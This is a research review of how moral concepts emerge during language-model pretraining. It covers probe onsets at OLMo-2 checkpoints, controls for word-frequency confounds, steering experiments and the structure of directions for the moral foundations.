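Test scores can miss changes inside a model. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) looked for these changes in two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained a separate network, called a crosscoder, to break down the hidden states from 32 training checkpoints into one shared list of features. A feature is a direction in the space of hidden states that is active for a recognizable kind of text, such as plural nouns. Each feature has a separate vector for each checkpoint, and the vector's length shows how strongly the feature is present at that checkpoint.

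Most features began to form around training step 1,000 of 143,000. Before that, the models mainly learned how often each word occurs and which words follow which. Features that respond to the previous token arose between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Features that depend on a wider context mostly arose between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

The link between complexity and timing was modest. Ge and colleagues had the AI model Claude Sonnet 4 rate the complexity of 100 random features from 1 to 5, and the ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with when the features reached peak strength. Complexity thus accounts for about a tenth of the variation in timing, too little to predict much about a single feature.

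The features' directions also changed sharply at about step 1,000, becoming nearly perpendicular to their earlier directions. A moral direction could change in the same way, in which case probes at two checkpoints might both be accurate while relying on quite different directions.

*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) describes features that first detect particular tokens and later respond to whole groups, such as nouns formed from verbs. These features keep changing in this way after the model's accuracy has levelled off. They move from specific to general, which is the opposite of coarse-to-fine order. The examples are grammatical, but they are a reason not to assume that models always learn broad concepts before narrow ones.

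### Is it only frequency and difficulty?

Models may simply learn common things early and hard things late. For single words, *A Distributional Perspective on Word Learning in Neural Language Models* (2025) found that models generally learn frequent words first, along with function words such as "the" and "of".

*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) examined more than 1,400 checkpoints of models with three different designs and between 14 million and 12 billion parameters. Three simple quantities explained up to 98% of the variation in the probabilities that models gave to words: how common the word is, how often it follows the few words before it, and how similar its meaning is to the context. Predictions first resembled the frequencies of single words, then of pairs, then of longer sequences. But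 these results are averages over ordinary words and sentences, so a model could learn or miss most moral distinctions without visibly changing them.

The best evidence that frequency is a cause comes from an experiment that changed it. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, asked models questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Small models first chose whichever country appeared more often in their training text, then whichever came first (or last) in the question, and then the right one. When the researchers selected training text in which all countries appeared about equally often, the preference for common names became much weaker and the models learned to answer correctly sooner.

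They also varied the number of practice sentences that compared countries.

| Share of practice sentences in the training text | What the small models learned |
|---|---|
| 0% or 0.01% | Common names, then position, and never the right answer |
| 0.1% | Common names, then position, then the right answer |
| 1% | Common names, then the right answer |

The data determined how long each phase lasted and whether it occurred, but did not reverse the order. Chan and colleagues found largely the same order in OLMo-2 models of up to 32 billion parameters, trained on natural text. The versions with 1 and 7 billion parameters never learned to compare countries by area. The 13-billion version learned to after about a trillion tokens, and the 32-billion version after about 400 billion. The experiments with altered text used only small models, so the evidence that frequency is the cause does not extend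 to the large ones.

How often a fact appears in the training data only partly explains whether a model learns it. *What Improves During Pretraining?* (2026) measured changes in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model between 83 billion and about 2.5 trillion tokens. The frequency of the answer was the strongest predictor of improvement, but it explained only about 2% of the variation. The model may have learned the most common facts before the measurements began. *LMEnt* (2025) also concluded that frequency alone does not determine which facts a model learns and forgets.

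Difficulty is harder to test because nobody has a good independent measure of it. Choshen and colleagues tried sentence length and the depth of the grammatical structure, but neither predicted well which contrasts would be hard for their models. Their models resembled a program that uses only word frequencies early in training, but the resemblance faded quickly. Evanson and her co-authors say they could not separate frequency from complexity. Liu's team did not control how often the training text required each skill, so the stable order they found could partly reflect how common the skills are in English text.

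Frequency only partly competes with the theory of modes as an explanation of learning order, because in that theory common patterns are usually strong ones. Differences in frequency are a problem for research on morality when they have nothing to do with moral structure. If "murder" is more common than "perjury", for example, a model may seem to learn about harm before dishonesty for that reason alone.

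### What carries over to moral concepts

None of Liu's 91 tasks tests moral concepts. The closest published example is a vocabulary question in which "malice" is the right definition of "rancor". Models learned the tasks in a stable order, even across skills as different as copying and translation. This makes a stable order for moral concepts more likely but doesn't show that there is one. Learning moral distinctions may depend more on the mixture of novels, sermons and forum arguments in the training text than learning capitalization does.

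The results also lend some support to only one of the orders that moral learning might follow, in which a model handles single features before combinations. They do not support a coarse-to-fine order, because copying is not a broader category that contains translation, and they give no reason to expect a model to learn care before sanctity.

The measures differ too. Liu's tasks require a model to produce the right answer, whereas a moral probe only has to detect a distinction in the model's hidden states, which may be possible much sooner. Probes also differ in their final accuracy. If a probe for care levels off at 95% and one for authority at only 82%, the care probe will probably pass an 80% threshold first, even if both reach nine-tenths of their final accuracy at the same checkpoint. A claim that one moral category comes before another is therefore stronger if it holds both when onset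 is defined by a fixed threshold and when it is defined by a share of final accuracy.

The checkpoints Liu's team used would also be too far apart to show much of the order among any moral distinctions that form early in training. The team sampled about 20 checkpoints over a trillion tokens, and very few of those would fall within the roughly 70 billion tokens that the early checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B cover.

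## When do moral words and moral meaning become readable inside a model?

The most direct evidence on timing comes from one study of one small model, OLMo-2 1B. Reblitz-Richardson trained new probes at every layer of all 37 early checkpoints, which run to step 36,000, and set the onset threshold at 0.70 accuracy on unseen pairs, averaged over the layers.

There are four sets of minimal pairs. The moral-word set has 240 pairs, such as betrayed/greeted. The sentiment and grammar sets have 210 pairs each. The sentiment pairs swap one adjective, as in "excellent food" and "terrible food", and the grammar pairs contrast a correct sentence with a faulty one like "She handed finished the report".

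The remaining 200 pairs keep the same main verb and change only a word or two, so the moral difference must come from how those words combine with the rest of the sentence. Reblitz-Richardson curated these context pairs by hand, in four constructions, and excluded 47 strongly loaded words such as "murder" and "torture".

| Construction | Sentence | Better act | Worse act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | She lied to her parents to … her younger brother | protect | humiliate |
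| Motive | He invited the new colleague to lunch to make her feel … | welcome | unwelcome |
| Target | He gave the last loaf of bread to the … stranger | hungry | wealthy |
| Target | She offered her warm coat to the … waiting in the rain | shivering child | bored heir |
| Consequence | He kept the secret about the surprise to keep his sister … | safe | hurt |
| Consequence | She held onto the savings to … future education | provide for her children's | deprive her children of any |
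| Role | The judge accepted the gift to free the … prisoner | innocent | guilty |
| Role | The senator added the amendment to … the whistleblowers | protect | expose |

Some of the labels are debatable. A judge who accepts a gift to free a prisoner is taking a bribe even if the prisoner is innocent, and giving bread to a wealthy stranger is more pointless than wrong. The two sets also make different contrasts: the context pairs contrast better with worse, while the moral-word pairs contrast moral with neutral. This could itself cause a difference in timing between them.

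### The onsets and the lexical floor

| Pairs | Onset (step) | Accuracy at onset | Accuracy at step 36,000 | Lexical floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral words | 1,000 | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Sentiment | 2,000 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Moral context | 5,000 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Grammar | 6,000 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.59 |

For the context pairs, Reblitz-Richardson repeated the measurement with four different splits into training and test pairs. The onsets were 4,000, 4,000, 7,000 and 7,000 steps, and the average of the four curves crossed 0.70 at step 5,000. The grammar onset falls within that range, so it is uncertain whether the grammar or the context-pair onset came first. The other onsets each come from a single split. All the onsets, including those for the context pairs, come from one training run, so repeating the split cannot show whether another model would learn in the same order.

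Reblitz-Richardson identifies a more serious weakness, visible in the last column of the table. A classifier that only counts words separates the moral-word pairs best, then sentiment, then context, then grammar, and the onsets follow exactly that ranking. The order of onsets may therefore reflect how well single words predict the answer in each data set, and be weak evidence of when the model learns moral meaning.

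At the earliest onset, step 1,000, the moral-word probe had an accuracy of 0.76, below the 0.86 floor set by word counting. The hidden states had begun to group moral words together, but they gave the probe less usable information than a simple classifier gets from the sentence itself.

The fixed threshold also favors moral words. Reaching an accuracy of 0.70 requires 43% of the total improvement over guessing for moral words, but 74% for context pairs.

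Reblitz-Richardson describes the moral-word and sentiment curves as jumping to their final level almost at once, and the other two as rising gradually over 3,000 to 5,000 steps. In Saxe's equations, strong patterns rise both earlier and faster than weak ones, so we would expect a contrast like this. But the contrast is less sharp than the description implies, since moral-word accuracy was about 0.75 at step 1,000 and did not reach 0.94 until step 4,000.

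The late onset for grammar is a reason to suspect that the probe is at fault. Evanson and colleagues tested small models by checking which sentence they assigned a higher probability, and found improvement on nearly all of the grammar tests within 300 steps. Reblitz-Richardson's probe uses averaged hidden states, which lose much of the word order that separates "handed the finished report" from "handed finished the report". The context and grammar probes both level off at 0.77, and Reblitz-Richardson leaves open whether this is the limit of the model or of the method.

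To check whether a probe has merely memorized words, researchers can train a probe on randomly labeled words, a control task that *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes. If that probe succeeds, accuracy on the real labels proves little. Researchers can also hold back every pair containing a particular word, such as "betray", from training and test the probe on those pairs alone. Reblitz-Richardson outlines this second check but did not run it, on the grounds that a different test of the context pairs is stricter. That is reasonable for the context pairs, but it remains unclear whether the probe for the moral-word pairs learned a list of words or something the words have in common.

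### Testing the probe on an unfamiliar construction

The stricter test trains a probe on three of the four constructions and tests it on the fourth. For example, "hungry" and "wealthy" are rarely the deciding words in the examples about motives, consequences and roles, so memorizing words from those examples does not help a probe much on the bread examples.

On the finished OLMo-2 1B, trained on about 2.2 trillion tokens, the probe's accuracy on unfamiliar constructions averaged 0.848, ranging from 0.80 to 0.91. Its accuracy on familiar constructions was only slightly higher, at 0.858. A word-counting classifier scored 0.598 on the unfamiliar constructions. On the role construction, where word counting is least useful, the probe reached 0.81.

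This is good evidence that the hidden states contain something general that the constructions share. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model derives moral value from context, but the test does not quite establish that. A language model represents "protect" and "safe" as similar, while a word-counting classifier treats them as no more related than "protect" and "Tuesday". A probe could therefore transfer from one construction to another using only the meanings of individual words, because the better act usually contains a pleasanter word ("welcome", "safe", "innocent") and the worse act a nastier one ("humiliate", "hurt", "guilty"). A fairer comparison would use a classifier that captures which words have similar meanings but ignores how they combine.

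The result on the target construction counts against this explanation. "Hungry" and "shivering" are unpleasant words that belong to the better act, so a probe that only detected pleasant words would get such pairs backwards. The actual probe scored at least 0.80 on that construction. However, Reblitz-Richardson's word-counting floors give credit for consistently reversed answers. If the transfer scores do too, a probe that only detected pleasant words could also score this high.

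Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, measured how badly a correlated feature can distort the scores of an accurate probe. Some of the probes were trained to detect whether a restaurant reviewer liked the service. In their training data, opinions of the service and the food agreed 90% of the time. Klein then changed only what the reviews said about the food. In probes that were statistically tied for accuracy, this moved the service score by 54% to 83% of the distance from bad service to good in one model, and by 25% to 63% in another. When the training data no longer linked food and service, the shift in the first model fell to between 2% and 28%.

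In pairs like "betrayed" and "greeted", the word that describes a wrong is also the more unpleasant one, so high accuracy cannot show whether a probe has learned moral content or unpleasantness. It would help to test pairs that separate the two, using sentences about events such as floods and illnesses, which are unpleasant but involve no wrongdoing.

Reblitz-Richardson also ran the transfer test at all 37 checkpoints. Accuracy was 0.55 before training, 0.67 at step 2,000, above 0.70 by step 3,000 and 0.78 at step 5,000. It leveled off near 0.82 around step 9,000 and was 0.83 at step 36,000. The role construction followed the same curve.

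These results complicate the order of onsets. When tested on a construction it had never seen, the probe passed 0.70 2,000 steps earlier than the ordinary probe did on constructions it had trained on. An unseen construction cannot be easier than a familiar one, so the difference must come from the measurement. The most likely reason is that the ordinary onset averages all 16 layers, including weak ones, while the transfer result seems to rely on the better layers. The distinction is easiest to read in layers 8 to 10.

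The gap between moral words and moral context therefore depends on the criterion.

| Criterion | Moral words | Moral context |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of 0.70, averaged over all layers | Step 1,000 | Step 5,000 |
| Accuracy of 0.70, with the transfer test for context | Step 1,000 | Step 3,000 |
| More accurate than word counting | About step 2,000 | By step 2,000 |

The last row combines two experiments. In the transfer test, the probe had overtaken the word-counting classifier by step 2,000. The result for moral words comes from a later paper, in which Reblitz-Richardson trained a separate probe for each moral foundation. The probes' average accuracy at step 2,000 was 0.87, just above the floor of 0.86. Moral context doesn't come first under any of the criteria, so the results fit an order in which models learn the moral associations of single words before meanings that depend on several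 words. But the delay could be 4,000 steps, or too short to detect with checkpoints 1,000 steps apart.

Even the longest of these delays is short. The transfer result stops improving much by step 9,000, after about 19 billion training tokens, which is less than 1% of the model's eventual total.

### Does care come before loyalty?

The moral-word pairs divide equally among the six moral foundations, so we can also test whether some foundations become readable before others. This table shows how many of 16 test sentences each foundation's probe classified correctly at its best layer.

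| Foundation | Step 0 | Step 1,000 | Step 2,000 | Step 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 11 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Care | 11 | 14 | 16 | 15 |
| Fairness | 12 | 12 | 16 | 16 |
| Liberty | 11 | 15 | 14 | 16 |
| Sanctity | 11 | 12 | 15 | 16 |
| Loyalty | 10 | 10 | 15 | 16 |

All six had reached a perfect score by step 3,000. The differences in the earlier columns are within sampling noise, so Reblitz-Richardson warns against reading them as an order, with authority first and loyalty among the last. The first column shows how large the noise is. Even an untrained model appears to get 10 to 12 sentences right, partly because each figure is the best of 16 layers.

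The widest gap, between authority and loyalty at step 1,000, is six sentences. If that had been the only planned comparison, a gap that wide would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. But six foundations make 15 comparisons, and the widest of 15 gaps will often look large by chance alone. Even a perfect score is imprecise. In the later paper, Reblitz-Richardson calculates that 16 out of 16 is compatible with a true accuracy as low as 0.79.

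The choice of sentences also affects the results. In an earlier version of the data set, results for liberty were unstable until Reblitz-Richardson removed supposedly neutral sentences that had some moral content.

The gap is worth testing again because *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* found a similar pattern. It measured how clearly seven finished base models separated each of five foundations from ordinary social norms. On average, authority was the clearest and loyalty the least clear. The match may be a coincidence, since the measurement and the models were different. A test with several hundred sentences per foundation, at the same early checkpoints, could settle the question. For now, there is no evidence that language models learn care before sanctity or authority before loyalty.

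### What happens after accuracy levels off

Moral-word accuracy hardly changes after step 4,000, so it cannot show whether the model's representation of moral words continues to develop. Reblitz-Richardson therefore introduced a second measure, fragility, which involves adding random noise to the hidden states and measuring a trained probe's accuracy again. The critical noise is the smallest noise level, from a fixed series running from 0.1 to 100, that lowers accuracy below 0.60. A low critical noise means the distinction the probe detects is fragile, and a high one means it is robust.

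At first, this measure seemed informative. Average critical noise rose from 0.5 before training to 18.3 at step 4,000, then fell to 4.7 by step 36,000, although accuracy stayed the same. Late layers tolerated about seven times as much noise as early ones.

Most of this turned out to be an effect of scale. The numbers in a hidden state are typically around 0.13 in the early layers and around 1.0 in the late ones. Noise of size 1 is about eight times as large as the signal in an early layer but about the same size as the signal in a late layer, so the early layer will look fragile even if it represents the distinction well. To correct for this, Reblitz-Richardson rescaled the hidden states so that the typical number had the same size in every layer and at every checkpoint.

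| Critical noise | Original scale | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Moral words, step 4,000 | 18.3 | 13.8 |
| Moral words, step 36,000 | 4.7 | 15.0 |
| Moral context, after accuracy levels off | 6.6 | 4.1 |
| Moral context, step 36,000 | 1.8 | 5.9 |
| Late layers compared with early ones, step 36,000 | 7 times | About 2 times |

The apparent decline disappears. Reblitz-Richardson does not treat the remaining difference between layers as real either, because rescaling equalizes the size of the numbers but not how they vary together. The fragility results therefore give little evidence that moral representations keep changing between steps 4,000 and 36,000. They also do not show an order among the foundations, because the uncertainty ranges for all six overlap.

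The measure is still useful for comparing the same layer in similar models, where differences in scale are smaller. Reblitz-Richardson used it this way to compare models after fine-tuning on different moral texts.

### Larger models and other languages

No other team seems to have repeated the study of moral words and moral context. Repeating it would be easy, because the code and sentences are public and the experiments took about six hours on a laptop.

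Reblitz-Richardson also ran the moral-word probe on a larger model, OLMo-3 7B, at 20 checkpoints spanning 1.4 million steps. The checkpoints are about 74,000 steps apart on average, twice the length of the whole period studied in the smaller model, which is too far apart to locate an onset in the first few thousand steps. No one has yet tested the context pairs on any larger model during training.

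An earlier study, *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), probed 360 checkpoints of Amber, a 7-billion-parameter model, for five related distinctions: true and false answers, toxic and harmless statements, stereotyped and fair sentences, good and bad handling of private information, and text with and without typing errors. Probe accuracy rose early in training, then fluctuated, and was highest in the middle layers. This agrees with Reblitz-Richardson's finding, in a different developer's model, that probes improve quickly and then level off.

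Qian's team did not compare when the five distinctions appeared, and the comparison would have been hard to interpret because they used a different data set for each distinction. The lexical floor is also a problem. According to *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), a few early-layer features that respond to particular words largely explain a toxicity probe's confidence.

The evidence is broader for fully pretrained models. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* examined seven base models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and found that all five foundations differed measurably from social norms. It tested this on text from Reddit posts that people had labeled, which is more natural than minimal pairs. But the results only show what models have learned by the end of pretraining.

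All of Reblitz-Richardson's sentences are in English, and OLMo's training text is mostly English. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) studied moral reasoning in six languages and included a case study of OLMo-2 32B. It traced the model's answers to similar passages in the training data and found that answers in different languages drew on different parts of the data and different stages of training. If frequency in the training data drives when a model learns a moral distinction, the model might learn the same distinction at different times in different languages. Nobody appears to have tested this at successive checkpoints.

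### Does the model use what a probe can read?

To find out whether readable information affects what a model writes, researchers have to intervene on the hidden states. They can remove a direction, or steer the model by adding one while it writes.

Several studies have found that directions readable inside a model can often, but not always, be used to steer it. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that the more clearly a concept separates in the hidden states, the easier it is to steer, across several families of models. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), however, editing the directions that probes found in Qwen3 14B barely changed which words the model predicted, even though the probes were often reasonably accurate. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) explains that this can happen when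 a concept is present in a form that does not line up with the model's output.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a truthfulness probe into components and removed them from the model. Removing components chosen partly for how active they were changed the model's behavior 17.6% of the time, nearly three times as often as removing the components that best matched the probe's direction.

There is good evidence that the directions for moral foundations affect the answers of fully trained models, so at least these broad categories are more than artifacts of the probe by the end of training. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* steered 14 models along the directions for five foundations and gave them a questionnaire about moral values. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the answers shifted steadily in the expected direction as the steering grew stronger.

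It is harder to say when they begin to matter. In *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, She, Li and colleagues (2025) studied emotions in the 7-billion-parameter model Crystal. They took checkpoints 15,000 steps apart, briefly trained each on dialogue, and extracted a direction for each emotion from pairs of short scenarios. They then steered the model along these directions and had ChatGPT rate the intensity of the emotion in its replies.

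Steering towards anger had no noticeable effect until about 68% of the way through training, then its effect grew sharply. Before that point, the model could already express anger if a prompt called for it. Fear also became steerable relatively early, while sadness, surprise and disgust came later and still gave inconclusive results at the end of training. If moral concepts behaved like this, a probe could detect them long before steering along the same direction could change the model's behavior.

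A newer study, *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026), suggests the opposite. It examined 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B for four traits, including "evil", meaning a disposition to harm and manipulate people. The researchers had the model continue descriptions of a malicious character and of a harmless one, and took the difference between the average hidden states as the direction for evil. After only 0.22% of pretraining, adding this direction made the model's writing more malicious. The effect was close to full strength by about 12 billion tokens, roughly what OLMo-2 1B is trained on in its first 6,000 steps.

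The true onset may be even earlier, because the method only works on models that can already write coherent text. The results were similar for a second model, Apertus-8B, although its first available checkpoint comes 1.4% of the way through training. Steering had a limited effect, raising the average score for evil from about 2 to about 14 out of 100 in one comparison.

The figures of 68% and 0.22% of training are hard to reconcile. The studies used different models and concepts, and anger is an emotion, not a moral judgment. But part of the disagreement may come from the same problem of scale that affected fragility. She and colleagues used one steering strength throughout, while Moskvoretskii and colleagues adjusted theirs to the typical size of the hidden states at each checkpoint, because that size changes greatly during pretraining. A fixed strength may be too weak at one checkpoint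 and sufficient at another, even if the model represents the concept equally well at both. She and colleagues say that the best strength differed between their two models and that they did not investigate why.

Both studies found that different concepts become steerable at different times. In OLMo-3, evil became steerable early, while humor was barely steerable by the end of pretraining. Moskvoretskii and colleagues attribute the difference to how common and how simple each trait is in the training text, but they did not measure either.

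The direction for evil also changed as training continued. At the earliest usable checkpoint, its cosine similarity with the final direction was only about 0.3, but directions from very early checkpoints could still steer the finished chat model. Early in training, sadistic behavior, as opposed to harm done for gain, became more common in the model's malicious writing.

Reblitz-Richardson made a preliminary attempt to test whether the model uses moral information, as well as whether probes can read it, by intervening on the hidden states of OLMo-3 7B at three checkpoints. The average effect on the model's output was close to zero before training, 7.84 halfway through and 7.95 at the end. The interventions had the most effect in the early layers, although probes worked best in the middle ones. The experiment had no control to show that the effect was specific to moral content, and its first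 trained checkpoint, at step 705,000, is far too late to show when the change happened.

The early steering result concerns malice in general. None of these experiments steered a model along the much narrower distinction between a lie that protects someone and one that humiliates them.

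## Does a general moral direction form before the specific categories?

A network that learned morality from coarse to fine would first acquire one direction separating moral text from neutral text. Directions for harm, unfairness and betrayal would develop from it later. Reblitz-Richardson seems to have published the only direct test of this, on the 37 early checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B. At every checkpoint, Reblitz-Richardson trained six probes, one for each moral foundation, to distinguish moral sentences from their neutral counterparts. The average cosine across the 15 pairs of probe directions measures how much the directions have in common.

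| Step | Average probe accuracy | Average cosine | Share of variation on a common axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.51 | 0.06 | 22% |
| 1,000 | 0.73 | 0.18 | 32% |
| 2,000 | 0.87 | 0.31 | 43% |
| 5,000 | 0.97 | 0.34 | 45% |
| 36,000 | About 0.97 | 0.29 | 41% |

The last column follows from the cosines. If *k* directions of length one all have cosine *c* with one another, their strongest common axis accounts for

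[1 + (k − 1)c] / k

of their total variation. With six directions, that is 17% when *c* is 0 and 100% when *c* is 1. At step 5,000, it is (1 + 5 × 0.34) / 6, or 45%. The real cosines are not all equal, but in the finished model the formula gives 38.7% and the measured share is 38.8%. The column therefore adds no evidence to the cosines, but it makes the size of the changes easier to see.

### Two readings of the curve

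If a network learns broad distinctions before fine ones, its representations of different moral concepts should become more alike and then less alike. In the four-act example, the cosine between the network's internal representations of hitting and cheating starts at zero. It rises to about 0.68 at 1.5τ, when the network has learned that people blame both acts but little else about them, and then falls to 0.27 as the network learns how they differ. The six moral directions also start out nearly unrelated, become more alike and then become less alike, which is consistent with the model refining a broad distinction.

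However, the average cosine falls by only 0.05 after its peak, whereas the cosine for hitting and cheating in the example falls by more than half. The peak is also low, at 0.34. If each direction consists of a part common to all six and a part specific to its foundation, a cosine of 0.34 means that the specific part is about 1.4 times as long as the common part. At step 1,000, it is about 2.1 times as long. The common part, which is the general direction, is shorter than the specific part at every checkpoint in the table. Reblitz-Richardson describes the structure as "set early and sharpened slowly".

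Noise makes the early part of the curve hard to interpret. Each probe has 2,048 weights and learns from only 32 pairs of sentences, so its direction is partly due to chance, which makes the probes' directions look less alike. In the middle and late layers of the finished model, retraining a probe on a random resample of its own sentences gave a direction with a cosine of about 0.82 to the original. The directions are presumably much noisier at step 1,000, where the probes are right only 73% of the time. Six noisy estimates of a single general moral direction could also have an average cosine of 0.18, so the model may briefly have had only one such direction.

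The later decline is uncertain for a different reason. In an earlier version of the analysis, which did not fix the random numbers used in training the probes, the average cosine jumped between about 0.28 and 0.38 from checkpoint to checkpoint. Fixing the random numbers removed these jumps, but they had been twice as large as the decline. The curve also comes from a single training run. Repeating the analysis with several sets of random numbers would show whether the decline is real.

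All six foundations become readable at about the same point in training, but a general moral direction could still have formed first. Each probe only has to tell moral sentences from neutral ones, and one general direction would let all six do that. A more direct test would train one probe to distinguish two foundations, such as harm and unfairness, and train another on five foundations to see whether it works on the sixth. If the general direction forms first, the probe trained on five foundations should succeed at an earlier checkpoint than the one that distinguishes two.

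Some evidence comes from a larger model, OLMo-3 7B. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) extracted a moral direction from the model for each of three collections of moral text and compared these directions with their final form. The cosine similarity was 0.869 at step 1,000 and reached 0.999 by the end of pretraining. A broad contrast between moral and neutral text therefore seems to settle early in this model too. But the three directions represent collections of text rather than moral categories, so they cannot show whether a general moral direction formed before the specific categories.

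### What do the six directions share?

Six probes might share a direction only because they all separate loaded sentences from plain ones. To check, Reblitz-Richardson trained six more probes on the finished OLMo-2 1B, for sentiment, formality, grammar, tense, number and topic. Each new probe used the same method and number of sentence pairs as the first six, and reached perfect accuracy in at least one layer.

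| Probes | Average cosine |
|---|---|
| Six moral foundations, each with its own neutral twins | 0.26 |
| Six non-moral concepts, each with its own neutral twins | 0.013 |
| Six non-moral concepts, all compared with the same 40 neutral sentences | 0.53 |

The last row shows why the twins matter. When every probe uses the same neutral sentences, all six detect whatever is peculiar to those sentences, which makes their directions look alike. The moral probes avoid this problem, so their common component is not just a product of the method.

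Still, the comparison favors the moral probes. Cruelty and betrayal are both kinds of wrongdoing, so we would expect them to have more in common than unrelated categories such as tense and topic. Six kinds of illness might share as much as the six moral foundations do. To show that the moral categories are unusual, the control would need six related non-moral categories.

The way the sentences were written may also contribute to the common component. Claude Sonnet 4.6 generated the candidate sentences for all six foundations, and Reblitz-Richardson compared the resulting directions with ones from 30 vignettes that psychologists had written and tested. In OLMo-2 7B, the two directions for the same foundation had cosines of only 0.07 to 0.21. By the same method, directions for different foundations had a higher average cosine, about 0.41, when they all came from Reblitz-Richardson's sentences.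 Noise must explain part of this difference, because there were only five vignettes per foundation, but it is still a reason not to treat the whole common component as moral.

Emotional tone is the most obvious alternative explanation, and Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that the experiment did not test it. The sentiment probe does not settle the question because the control compared it only with the other non-moral probes. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) extracted directions for different emotions from two open models and found that the main axis among them followed human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is. The moral directions could share this axis, since the moral sentences are probably less pleasant than their neutral counterparts.

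However, tone does not explain everything models do with moral content. *Value Entanglement* (2026) examined how models confuse moral goodness with other kinds of value, such as correct grammar and economic worth. It repeated the test with sentences that were pleasant or unpleasant but morally neutral. Pleasantness reproduced the confusion with grammar in only one model. It may have contributed to the confusion with economic value, since ratings of the two were significantly correlated in 8 of 19 models. These ratings came from finished models, so they do not show what the directions in OLMo-2 have in common or whether tone was more important early in training.

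### Is there a level in between?

Moral Foundations Theory has two groups of foundations, individualizing (care, fairness and liberty) and binding (loyalty, authority and sanctity). These groups could form a level between "moral" and the specific foundations. If so, a network that learns broad distinctions before fine ones might distinguish the two groups before it distinguishes the foundations within them.

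Reblitz-Richardson tested for these groups in the finished model by comparing the average cosine within groups to the average between groups. At layer 7, the average was 0.265 within groups and 0.260 between them, so foundations in the same group were hardly more alike than those in different groups.

To judge whether such a difference could be chance, Reblitz-Richardson calculated it for all ten ways of dividing the six foundations into two groups of three. Even if the predicted division had fitted best, the probability of that happening by chance would have been one in ten, so the test could not have reached the usual significance threshold of one in twenty. The lack of a significant result is therefore not evidence either way. The ranking is more informative, because the predicted division never came higher than fourth at any layer, though a small effect could still exist.

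*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* examined how the categories are arranged in seven base models from four families (Llama, Mistral and two generations of Qwen) and in their post-trained versions. For each pair of foundations, it measured how far apart Reddit posts about the two fell along a direction contrasting them. It did not include liberty. The distances did not match the theory's two groups either, but they agree well with the cosines in OLMo-2 1B.

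| Pattern | *Tracing Moral Foundations* | OLMo-2 1B, layer 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty and authority are close | All 14 models | Highest cosine of the 15 pairs (0.33) |
| Fairness is closer to authority than to care | 12 of 14 models | Cosines of 0.29 and 0.26 |
| Sanctity stands apart | 12 of 14 models | Second-lowest average cosine with the others (0.24), after care (0.23) |

The two studies used different models, sentences and measures, so the arrangement is unlikely to be an accident of one data set. Sanctity also stood apart in Landy and Bartels's study of people, although care did not.

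Reblitz-Richardson puts more weight on another pattern. A clustering method grouped care with sanctity at 10 of 16 layers, perhaps because both concern protection. This grouping looks weaker than the patterns in the table. Reblitz-Richardson published all the cosines for three layers, and at each of them care was closer to some other foundation than to sanctity, while sanctity was closest to authority.

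If models learn moral categories from coarse to fine, this arrangement suggests they would separate sanctity and care from the rest early, and loyalty from authority last. That order would be worth testing because it is based on the structure of finished models and doesn't match the theory's two groups. *Tracing Moral Foundations* examined only finished models, so it doesn't show whether the categories separated in that order.

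The researchers also looked for distinctions within the foundations using sparse autoencoders, networks that break a hidden state into many features, only a few of which are active at once. For each foundation, they took the ten features closest to its direction in each sampled layer and collected the web text that activated those features most. GPT-5.1 described what the passages had in common, and people checked the descriptions.

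In a post-trained Llama model, features for physical suffering and emotional distress both lay close to the direction for care. In the base version, one feature near that direction responded to text about early childhood and another to text about safety policy. In the base version of Qwen3, features near the authority direction responded to text about the founding of institutions. Many of these features look more like topics than moral distinctions. A model can distinguish passages about childcare from passages about public safety without distinguishing two ways of treating someone badly. The search also found no clear features for loyalty, which the researchers attribute to the limited amount of text they sampled.

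### Good against bad

The directions discussed so far separate moral text from neutral or conventional text. Separating good from bad is a different distinction, and finished models do not always represent it strongly. Li, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, studied 23 models using everyday actions that people had judged. For each foundation, they averaged the hidden states for the clearest virtues and for the clearest vices, after subtracting the overall average. A negative cosine between the two averages means that virtue and vice lie in opposite directions.

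| Foundation | Average cosine between virtue and vice | Models with a positive cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Authority/subversion | 0.65 | 21 of 23 |
| Care/harm | 0.31 | 18 of 23 |
| Fairness/cheating | −0.29 | 4 of 23 |
| Loyalty/betrayal | −0.56 | 2 of 23 |
| Sanctity/degradation | −0.75 | 0 of 23 |

If the main division in all moral content were between good and bad, every cosine would be negative. For care and authority, the subject of an action seems to matter more than whether the action is right. Bandaging a wound and causing one, for example, both involve injury. The models may still distinguish right actions from wrong ones, since a probe trained to ignore the subject might separate them. But if the subject is already the stronger pattern early in training, Saxe's theory suggests that a model would learn that a sentence is about injury before it learns whether someone is causing or treating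 it.

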